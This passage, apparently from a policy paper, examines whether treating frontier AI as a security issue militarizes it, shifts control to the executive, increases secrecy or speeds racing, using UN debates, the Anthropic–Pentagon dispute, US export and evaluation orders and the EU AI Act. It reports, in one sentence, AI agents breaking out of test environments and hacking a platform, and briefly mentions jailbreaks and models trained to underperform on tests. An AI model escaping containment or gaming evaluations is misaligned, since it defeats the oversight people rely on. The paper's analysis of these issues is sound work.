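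The norms have a poor record of restraining states. In December 2015, the same month the General Assembly called on states to be guided by them, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. There may have been more such attacks without the norms, but that would be hard to show.

It is just as hard to show that the forum militarized cyberspace. Armed forces did expand their cyber operations during these years, but the United States set up its Cyber Command in 2009 after malware had entered classified Pentagon networks, and it had spent the preceding years voting against the UN resolution. It built a cyber force because networks were useful to attack and dangerous to leave undefended. The First Committee also did not take over the rest of the subject. Governments negotiated a cybercrime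 convention elsewhere in the UN, and engineers continued to set the internet's technical standards.

Of the three cases, cyber most resembles frontier AI, because much of the technology is commercial and states gain from being better at it than their rivals. It suggests that a security forum does little to intensify or ease a military competition that is already under way. Two differences limit the comparison. The UN experts discussed how states should behave and did not try to measure how good each side's tools were, whereas talks on frontier AI might well turn to what the models can do. Cyber weapons are also cheap and many people can make them, but frontier models come from a small number of companies with enormous data centers, so a government that wanted to take control of them would know where to find them.

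### The Security Council on AI

Brazil came closest to stating the securitization objection at the July 2023 meeting. Its delegate argued that developers had built AI mostly for civilian use, so it was too early to treat it mainly as a peace and security issue, and asked members "not to overly securitize the topic" by concentrating discussion in the Council. Brazil preferred the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat. Ghana also wanted the wider membership involved, though it favored confidence-building measures such as voluntary notifications about military AI. Switzerland and Malta thought the Council had a responsibility to monitor AI for threats to peace. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had predicted that members would disagree about whether the Council was the right body to discuss AI.

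The Council has since returned to AI several times, and some speakers have become much more alarmed. The organizers of a September 2025 debate wanted little more than an exchange of views (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). Members differed over whether governance should be central or national, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. On September 23, 2026, France called a meeting on frontier AI. It was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibilities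 because it gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise.

Reuters quotes the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio telling members at that meeting that the Council "faces an unprecedented threat". This is a securitizing move by almost any definition, although Bengio described a danger to everyone and did not cast any particular state as the enemy. The accompanying proposals were mild. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards to measure capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

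The audience did not fully accept the alarm either. In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for Xinhua, Shang and Tan (2026) write that Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause. Kratsios also warned against letting the dialogue drift toward global governance. The Council's discussion also did not keep the subject out of other forums. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate that month mentioned AI, with control, accountability and fair access as prominent concerns. Only five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

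The Council met again on November 24, this time to discuss AI, drones and conflict resolution. Guterres told the ambassadors that killer robots must have no place in the future, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). After more than three years of such meetings, the Council still has few means of acting on AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published shortly before the French meeting, finds that the Council lacks structured access to technical expertise and that its permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated body.

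*Aware but Unwired* recommends clarifying how AI bears on Article 39 of the UN Charter, under which the Security Council can determine that a threat to peace exists. This might worry an objector, because such a finding allows the Council to impose sanctions and even authorize force. If the Council made one about an AI system, it would accept the threat and gain the legal power to take exceptional measures in a single decision. It has not done so, and a strategic stability dialogue would have no such power.

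Russia has been the most persistent in arguing that the Council is the wrong place to discuss AI, but its reasons have changed. In 2023 it said that nobody had shown a concrete link between AI and international peace. In September 2026 its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, complained that Western countries dominate the Council and might use it to entrench their lead in AI, while Africa, Asia and Latin America would hardly be heard. His speech, covered in *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, proposed two other forums, both of which also deal with security. AI-assisted hacking would go to the Global Mechanism, the successor to the UN's working group on information security, and military AI to the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Like the opponents of the climate resolution, Russia objects mainly to the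 Council's membership, and a government can make that objection while treating AI as a matter of national survival at home.

### A narrower premise

Premise 1 is too strong if it means that putting a subject on a security forum's agenda is enough to securitize it. AIDS, climate change and information security were all discussed in security forums for many years without coming under military control as a result. An objector can still say that such forums influence which parts of a subject get attention. The Council's practical interest in AIDS centered on peacekeepers, and a discussion of AI in November 2026 turned partly to drones. Officials tend to notice the parts of a problem their own institutions can handle. In talks between defense officials, military uses of frontier AI would probably crowd out its effects on jobs or schools, though this does harm only if nobody discusses those effects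 elsewhere.

The comparisons are also limited because they all come from the UN, where many meetings are public and a state that dislikes a securitizing move can object or, in the Council, sometimes veto it. Strategic stability talks are private and much smaller, so the slow bureaucratic securitization that the Paris School describes would be easier to start there and harder for outsiders to notice.

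Premise 1 therefore holds only under some conditions. Talks on frontier AI would deepen its securitization if the officials involved took over work that civilian bodies could do, or restricted information and contacts that had been open. Governments would decide much of this when they set the terms of the talks. Talks with a mandate to exchange warnings about AI incidents, in which civilian AI institutes took part and after which a summary was published, would carry less of this risk than a standing panel of cleared defense officials.

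## Whether security framing hands control to militaries

Premise 2 of the objection is that control over an issue passes to militaries and security agencies once it becomes a security matter. Control of an AI model includes the powers to decide how developers train it, when they release it, who may use it and what for. An army can hold one of these powers without the others. In 2026 the US government tried to take two of them from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to decide what the armed forces could do with Claude, and the Commerce Department decided who could access its newest versions.

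### How control could move

Talks could give militaries more influence through the choice of delegates. If a defense ministry leads the delegation, its officials draft the national position and hear what the other side discloses, and colleagues elsewhere in government start to treat them as the experts. But leading the talks gives these officials no authority over AI companies.

An agreement could create such authority. A government that promises to notify a rival about AI incidents must first learn about them, so it will probably require companies to report them. But the military need not run that system. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an arms control treaty, American chemical companies send their declarations to the Commerce Department.

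Money is another source of control. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic told the court that the Pentagon's later sanctions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone. The potential loss is much larger than the award because many of Anthropic's customers are defense contractors. A defense ministry can therefore threaten an AI company with losses far greater than the ministry's own spending there.

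The political scientist Davutoğlu describes a slower version of this process in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*. US defense units experiment with frontier models, agencies seek early access to them, and security officials consult AI executives about risks and competitors. Each step is modest, but together they make the companies part of the national security system, even though the United States has not nationalized any of them. This resembles the Paris School's account of securitization through office routine.

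Governments also have legal powers they can use quickly. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies give priority to defense orders. Two procurement laws let the defense secretary exclude suppliers that endanger sensitive systems, and export control law covers technology that foreigners might obtain, even inside the United States. Congress passed these laws years ago, so officials can use them without a new vote, unlike the minister in Copenhagen theory, who has to persuade parliament before sending troops into a laboratory.

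### Whose safety standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies are replacing the armed forces' demanding safety standards with looser methods of their own. The methods behind the military standards go back to Cold War nuclear engineering. Critics of securitization often fear nearly the reverse, that military rules will replace the civilian ones that protect the public.

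Traditional safety engineering starts from a risk threshold, the level of danger above which somebody must act. Engineers must then show that a system, in a particular use, stays below it. One common scale grades safety functions by how often they fail when needed, and the range is 1 to 10 percent of the time at the lowest grade and 0.001 to 0.01 percent at the highest.

AI companies mostly test models' general capabilities and use "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. These methods can reveal a good deal about a model without showing how often it will mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier. Khlaaf and West also object to the borrowing of established terms. A "safety case" used to mean a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific job in a defined setting. Companies now apply the term to much vaguer claims, such as that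 a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe. A military buyer who hears the term may assume that these claims meet the older standard of proof.

Khlaaf and West blame talk of a race with China for the military's lower safety thresholds for AI. They give the example of the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was set up to work out how to evaluate AI models for defense use but was replaced by a unit devoted to "rapid user-centric experimentation". Lower thresholds could also spread to civilian uses, because military and civilian engineers borrow each other's standards. A threshold that the military has lowered for AI may later serve as a precedent for police forces or electricity grids.

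The argument is persuasive about the mismatch in methods but weaker on the spread to civilian life, which Khlaaf and West present as a danger without identifying a civilian regulator that has relaxed a threshold for this reason. Parts of their case against the models' abilities are also dated, because models have improved a great deal since early 2025, although a more capable model still doesn't come with a known failure rate. The paper is awkward support for premise 2 because, although it suggests that security framing can lower safety standards, the people who gain control in its account are AI developers, who end up deciding how much risk soldiers and civilians should bear.

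### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them were looser than its commercial ones and allowed work such as offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could neither see what the military asked Claude nor switch the model off. The Pentagon knew about the restrictions when it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

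The dispute began in fall 2025, during negotiations to put Claude on a new military platform. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on choosing human targets and on surveillance, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough to choose human targets and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

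On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused on February 26.

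The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Civilian agencies quickly complied. The Treasury and the State Department stopped using Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it. JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that OpenAI then made a new deal to supply the Pentagon.

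The formal determination came on March 3. In a four-page supporting memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior mid-operation, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The next day he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case protects sensitive military systems against sabotage by an adversary. It does not let a defense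 secretary cut a company off from civilian agencies or forbid contractors to deal with it on unrelated work. The government had already backed down on the last point when its lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

The federal appeals court in Washington handled the other designation, under a 2018 procurement law, and was much more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing wartime decisions about AI against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably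 feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also worried that overly constrained models could shut down and ruin military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Lin's ruling lifted the government-wide ban and the ban on dealings with contractors, while the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and keep it out of defense contracts. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably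 grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

The dispute gives premise 2 less support than it first appears to. The Pentagon gained no say in how Anthropic trains Claude or when it releases new versions, and it did not carry out its threat to compel supply. It won the right to refuse a supplier whose terms it disliked, and armies normally decide how to use what they buy. Stronger evidence comes from Hegseth's attempt to use a law about sabotage to cut Anthropic off from thousands of private customers, which a judge stopped only after the company sued. Other developers have presumably noticed what can happen to a company that refuses the Pentagon.

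The case also complicates Khlaaf and West's argument, because the AI company wanted the stricter limit and the military wanted to remove it. A contract clause is a poor substitute for a safety case, but Anthropic did argue that the technology was not ready to kill without supervision.

### The June directive

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an export control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, gives two reasons for the order. Commerce cited technologies "essential to the national security of the United States", and it disagreed with Anthropic about a possible jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards that adversaries might exploit.

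An AI company doesn't usually know the nationality of all its users. A French engineer in Chicago may share an account with an American colleague. Anthropic avoided this problem by suspending both models for all customers, so a rule about foreigners also cut off Americans.

Politicians started to calm the dispute within days. After the G7 summit in France that month, Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, and the White House and the company began working on a way to judge how serious a flaw in a model is. The suspension was temporary, and Anthropic had publicly released newer Fable models by November. RUSI's account, written soon after the summit, leaves open whether Commerce withdrew the directive or Anthropic satisfied it. The difference matters for premise 2 because the episode was a short and clumsy intervention if Commerce backed down, but if Anthropic had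 to change its safeguards to get its models back on sale, a government department had exercised something close to a veto over a commercial release.

RUSI treats the directive as part of the securitization of frontier AI, along with an executive order on government access before release. It argues that a narrow circle of officials increasingly decides who may use these models, on grounds that outsiders cannot examine. It also expects the cut-off to make foreign governments more eager to have their own models. In Britain, a coalition including the defense companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". They must have been preparing this before June, so the directive cannot be the main cause. But the case suggests an indirect route to military influence, in which one country's civilian restrictions lead its allies to build AI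 with the help of arms manufacturers.

### Military control and executive control

The directive was in some ways the more forceful of the two interventions, since it took products away from paying customers worldwide, and it came from a department that mostly deals with trade. The broadest order in the Pentagon dispute also came from outside the Pentagon, from the president. Hegseth had no power to make the Treasury stop using Claude. Different offices in the administration treated the company differently. Lin's order cites April news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. In early June the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation (Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*), less than two weeks before Trump said the threat had passed.

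The evidence of 2026 therefore fits a revised premise better than the original one. The revised premise is that security framing gives more control to the executive, meaning the president and the departments that answer to the president, whether or not the military is involved. An objector could reply that export control officials are security professionals in the Paris School's sense, and therefore count among the "security agencies" in premise 2. That is reasonable, but it makes the premise cover almost any official who uses a security law.

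If the danger were military control, governments could reduce it by sending diplomats and scientists to talks instead of generals, or by moving AI from an arms control forum to a trade one, but neither step would have stopped Lutnick. Guarding against executive control requires other protections, such as narrower statutes, published reasons and courts willing to examine a claim of national security. Lin and the Washington judges differed most sharply on how closely courts should examine such claims.

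Neither intervention resulted from strategic stability talks. The Pentagon dispute began with a software contract in 2025, and the directive followed a product launch. The directive also came a month after the Beijing summit, but neither government's published account of that meeting mentions AI. Objectors can cite both cases as evidence that officials who see AI as a security matter use unusual powers, but not as evidence that diplomatic talks led those officials to see AI that way.

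Talks with a rival could still lead to more state control of AI companies. A government that has accepted an obligation toward a rival has a new reason to supervise its companies, and may find it convenient to use powers it already has. The risk would be small for a hotline but considerable for an agreement to limit what models can do, which would require the government to check that its own developers were complying.

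### Whether state control is more accountable

Defenders of state control can ask why a private company should have these powers. Hegseth attacked Anthropic partly on democratic grounds, arguing that the president and the American people should direct the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". Citizens can vote out a president but have no vote on Anthropic's terms of service, which the company can rewrite whenever it likes.

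Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more careful version of this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer agrees with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on. This is a fair point about a tool already in use in wartime, and a good reason to choose another supplier, but it is a much weaker reason to try to drive the first one out of business.

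Khlaaf and West reach a similar view of private power from the opposite political direction. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who held that technologists in a democracy should measure a risk and leave elected and regulatory bodies to decide how much of it society should accept. On this view, AI companies that set their own risk thresholds are making a decision that belongs to the public.

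The accountability argument relies on checks that security powers tend to disable. Davutoğlu points out that integration with the security state usually brings classified evaluations and less transparency. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic did not see the documents behind its formal designation until after it had sued, and the public learned how thin they were from Judge Lin. A smaller company might not have been able to afford the lawsuit. Lin also found that the officials wanted to make an example of a critic, so in her reading the government had used its power to discourage the public argument that accountability requires.

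State control can take a better form. RUSI contrasts American practice with the European Union's AI Act, under which a civilian office may demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. The Act sets out the office's powers, so companies can read them in advance and critics can quote them. The case for public authority over AI developers is strong, but it mostly supports this kind of regulation.

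Congress could also settle the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon by deciding whether the government may use AI to conduct bulk surveillance of Americans and how much human judgment a lethal weapon requires. These decisions would then not be left to a company's usage policy or a defense secretary's memorandum. An "all lawful uses" standard relies on existing law, and Anthropic's complaint about surveillance was that this law predates the technology.

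## Whether security framing increases secrecy

Premise 3 of the objection is that secrecy around frontier AI grows once governments treat it as a security matter. Much about frontier AI is secret already, for reasons that have little to do with governments. Four kinds of secrecy need separating, because they affect different people:

- Classified government criteria hide the rules by which officials judge a model, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply them fairly.
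- Restricted publication keeps findings from other researchers, including those who might have spotted a mistake.
- Protection of model weights keeps thieves from copying a model. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer's permission.
- Confidential diplomacy keeps the public, and often legislatures, from learning what governments tell each other.

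### The June executive order

The clearest example of classified criteria comes from the United States. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. On June 2 President Trump responded with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Much of the order concerns defending computer systems against AI-assisted attacks, but Section 3 deals with the models themselves.

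Under Section 3, officials develop classified tests of a model's cyber abilities and use them to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting officials from the White House and other agencies. A participating developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government select together. These partners also get the model early, partly so they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. RUSI calls the government's early access a "preview before the preview".

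Participation is voluntary, and Section 3 expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. But Breaking Defense (2026) points out that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's role, because the order requires officials to build the tests whether or not companies participate.

There are good reasons to classify the tests. Published hacking tests would show adversaries which techniques American intelligence worries about most, and a developer could train a model to do badly on them. These reasons don't obviously apply to the rest of the framework, which officials finished at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not reveal what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies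 would get the details. Fortune (2026) found that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, where the thresholds lay or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed questions that nobody outside could answer, including whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

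The White House has not explained why it won't publicly release its AI model evaluation framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, suggests that the motive may be national security or a wish to avoid outside advice. Forlini also quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

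In September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Trump to publish the framework. Signatories to the letter (ARI 2026) range from the free-market R Street Institute to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accept that officials may need to withhold parts of it, but want to see the standards, requirements and how the process works. They also warn that rules known only to the largest companies put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

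On June 26, two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newest models off the market, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Nobody publishes the terms of such requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI could have refused. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported such a case, but outsiders could not check for one because the list of partners is unpublished.

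Some outside scrutiny may also come from auditors hired by the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31. This will help the public only if the auditors can publish what they find.

### The European Union's published powers

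The European Union has also given itself powers to examine commercial models, but the rules are public. In the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, *Article 91* lets the Commission demand documents and other information from developers of general-purpose models. *Article 92* lets its AI Office evaluate a model if that information does not settle whether the developer is complying, or if officials want to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Its request for access must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and fines for refusing. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

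*AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by another law firm, Cooley, contrasts the classified American benchmark with the EU's public criteria for sorting AI by risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This measure is crude, because a smaller, better-designed model may be more dangerous than a larger one, but critics can at least see the number and argue that it is wrong.

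These powers are extensive even though they are public. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to ask for a model's source code, its weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. Officials can also tell the developer to switch off any logging that would record what they are testing. In an emergency, they can keep a model off the market before any formal proceedings. A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can see the documents behind them, with confidential parts removed.

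EU experts must also protect confidential information, and Nemko Digital notes that the first requests to developers did not involve publishing any findings. But Europeans know the rules their officials follow in keeping results confidential, whereas Americans outside the process don't know the results or most of the rules.

The comparison is somewhat too favorable to Europe. The AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it does not cover the subjects on which European governments are most secretive. The AI Office has also had little time to use its powers. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* says the office sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies, but Agence Europe reported that only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety at the time. Lawfare's *How Much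 Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding that its projected staff and budget look inadequate. The NSA almost certainly knows more about hacking than the AI Office does. Still, the EU has shown that a government can claim intrusive powers over frontier models while disclosing what those powers are.

### Outside evaluators and other countries

RUSI expects the American approach to have three consequences: fragmentation of access, exclusion of other countries, and capture, in which a government shapes what AI companies offer because each company has to negotiate with it alone. Fragmentation makes work harder for the independent organizations that test models for safety and security, which already lack an agreed standard for how much access they need. The EU's code of practice asks developers to provide "appropriate access" without defining it, and some security researchers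 with special access from AI companies are unsure how much of a model they can examine. Evaluators will need deeper access as models become more sophisticated. RUSI fears that a government tier of access with criteria outsiders can't see will cause further fragmentation and leave the people responsible for assurance least able to provide it. It also notes that some evaluators have moved closer to national security institutions to develop their methods.

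Much of this confusion predates the order. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019, citing possible misuse for disinformation, and developers have set their own tiers of access ever since. The order makes the problem harder to fix because evaluators cannot align their methods with a government standard they aren't allowed to read.

Governments outside the United States do not know whether they will be excluded or can become trusted partners. The June cut-off encouraged a push for national models, and RUSI also expects more reliance on open-weight models, which anyone can download and no foreign official can withdraw. Many of the best are Chinese. Singapore's national AI program builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. RUSI thinks American secrecy could therefore increase Chinese influence, even though the policy is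 meant to preserve an American lead. But these Chinese models were already popular before June, partly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, so the order can only add to an existing trend.

### Model weights and research papers

Companies would guard their model weights even if no government saw AI as a security matter, because a thief who copies them gets a product that was very expensive to develop. The AI Act, which is ordinary product regulation, requires developers of models with systemic risk to have adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on, as Nemko Digital notes. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department planned an export control category covering model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to Harvard Law Review.

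There are good reasons to keep some model weights secret, whatever one thinks of securitization. A developer cannot recall a model that thieves have copied, and the thieves can remove its safeguards. Publishing weights lets outsiders study a model and gives poorer countries access to it, but these benefits are a weak argument for releasing a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

The evidence on research is more mixed. Without being asked by a security agency, OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data and methods out of its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. Security agencies have tried to restrict publication in other fields. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society that publishing papers on cryptography might break export law. The researchers went ahead, and open cryptography became the basis of online commerce.

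For AI, the best evidence that security framing restricts publication concerns the government's own research. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the center signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials then told the center to pause its public reports while they implemented the executive order. As premise 3 predicts, a civilian body stopped telling the public about its reviews because of a security policy, though the pause may have been temporary.

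### Transparency through arms control

Defenders of security talks have a strong reply, which is that arms control has often forced militaries to reveal things they would otherwise have hidden. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their strategic nuclear forces twice a year, notified each other when missiles and bombers moved, and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. They completed more than 300 inspections and sent about 25,000 notifications. No health ministry, trade body or UN scientific panel has obtained comparable access to a great power's weapons. Defenders therefore see a security forum as the most likely place for rivals to learn about each other's frontier AI, because governments already exchange such secrets there.

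Some security scholars would add that secrecy between rivals is a danger in itself. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, her 2025 collection with Brundage and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest risk comes from a long period when neither side knows how close the other is to AI that matches humans across most tasks. Governments may then act on exaggerated fears. Kreps thinks more transparency would help, though in some formal models of racing, knowing a rival's progress can also make matters worse.

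This answer is incomplete because transparency toward a rival is different from transparency toward the public. Under New START, the United States and Russia published total numbers but shared much of the detailed data only with each other. An AI agreement on this model could reassure China without giving outside evaluators any information. The gains in transparency also depend on political relations. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

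Agreement may also be impossible without confidential talks. President Kennedy helped to end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 by privately promising to remove American missiles from Turkey, a concession he thought he could not make in public. But the public believed for years that firmness alone had worked, which was a dangerous lesson. Diplomats will want privacy in any forum, including a trade ministry, so this secrecy is a poor reason to keep AI out of security talks in particular.

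### How much inspection a state can bear

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, attributes the rarity of agreements like New START to a problem with monitoring. Suppose two rivals would both save money by limiting their weapons. Each must accept some monitoring so that the other can check for cheating. But an inspector who can confirm that a state has only 100 missiles may also learn where they are and how to destroy them. If even the least monitoring that would reassure one side would make the other easier to attack, the two cannot make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

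In Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, Saddam Hussein's government feared that UN weapons inspectors would help its enemies, and in 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. A deal to limit the number of missile submarines can work because satellites can verify it by counting them in port, without revealing where they hide at sea.

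Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent of a submarine in port, which can be counted from outside. The United States and China might agree not to train any model above a certain size without first testing it for dangerous abilities, and each might let the other inspect a large data center. Without going inside, inspectors could estimate the center's power use and perhaps its number of chips. They could then work out roughly how large a model it could train, but not whether the chips were running a chatbot, designing drugs or training a hacking system.

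To find out what an AI developer is doing at a site, inspectors would need intrusive access. Records of each chip's activity would reveal the size and timing of a training run, and probably a good deal about the company's methods. Testing the model would give the best evidence, but it would bring a rival's officials close to the weights. Unlike a missile, a model could be copied during an inspection and would work just as well in another country. Plans of the cooling, power and network systems would help anyone who wanted to sabotage the site, which is a serious concern if great powers deter each other by threatening sabotage.

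In the same collection, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe conclude that AI lies in a "dead zone" for traditional arms control, because military and civilian uses are so closely mixed that verification would intrude on military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel to make military AI recognizable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Other researchers have looked for technical ways to reveal less. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed chips that would save a fingerprint of a model at intervals during training, which inspectors could check against the developer's account of the training. This would bring the monitoring a rival needs closer to what a state would accept, but both governments would have to trust the chips.

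The trade-off mainly affects agreements to limit AI. A government can tell its rival about an escaped AI system without opening a data center or revealing the weights or network plans. More modest measures such as this are therefore the most likely to keep rivals better informed without creating new risks of theft.

### Secrets with and without a reason

Premise 3 is right about classified criteria and about officials holding back their own test results. A security policy directly caused both to grow in the United States in 2026, though the policy was domestic and did not come out of talks with a rival. The premise explains much less about the secrecy of model weights, company research and diplomatic confidences. Companies and governments would keep many of these secret anyway, and sometimes should.

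A government can still stretch a good reason for secrecy to cover things that don't need it. One test is whether publishing an item would help someone steal a model, attack a data center or cheat on an evaluation. Publishing the NSA's hacking tests or the layout of a server hall would help. It is much harder to see how a thief could use the procedure for appealing a decision or the rules for choosing a trusted partner.

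## Whether security framing accelerates racing

A government that cannot see how far a rival has progressed may hurry in case it is behind. Secrecy could therefore help cause the faster race to build frontier AI that premise 4 of the objection predicts. "Faster" can mean that companies and governments put more money and people into the work, or that they release models after less testing. Extra money can also pay for safety research, so most of the worry about racing is about reduced testing.

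### The security dilemma

States that only want to be safe can still end up in a race. Much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less secure, and they respond. Scholars call this the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) gives the example of Germany in the First World War, which took up chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides then suffered, and neither army gained much.

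Frontier AI fits this pattern well because outsiders cannot tell what a data center's chips are doing. A cautious defense ministry will prepare for the worst, and its preparations will look just as alarming to the other side. Officials who call AI a contest for national survival make this worse by encouraging the rival to assume the worst about every building whose purpose is unclear.

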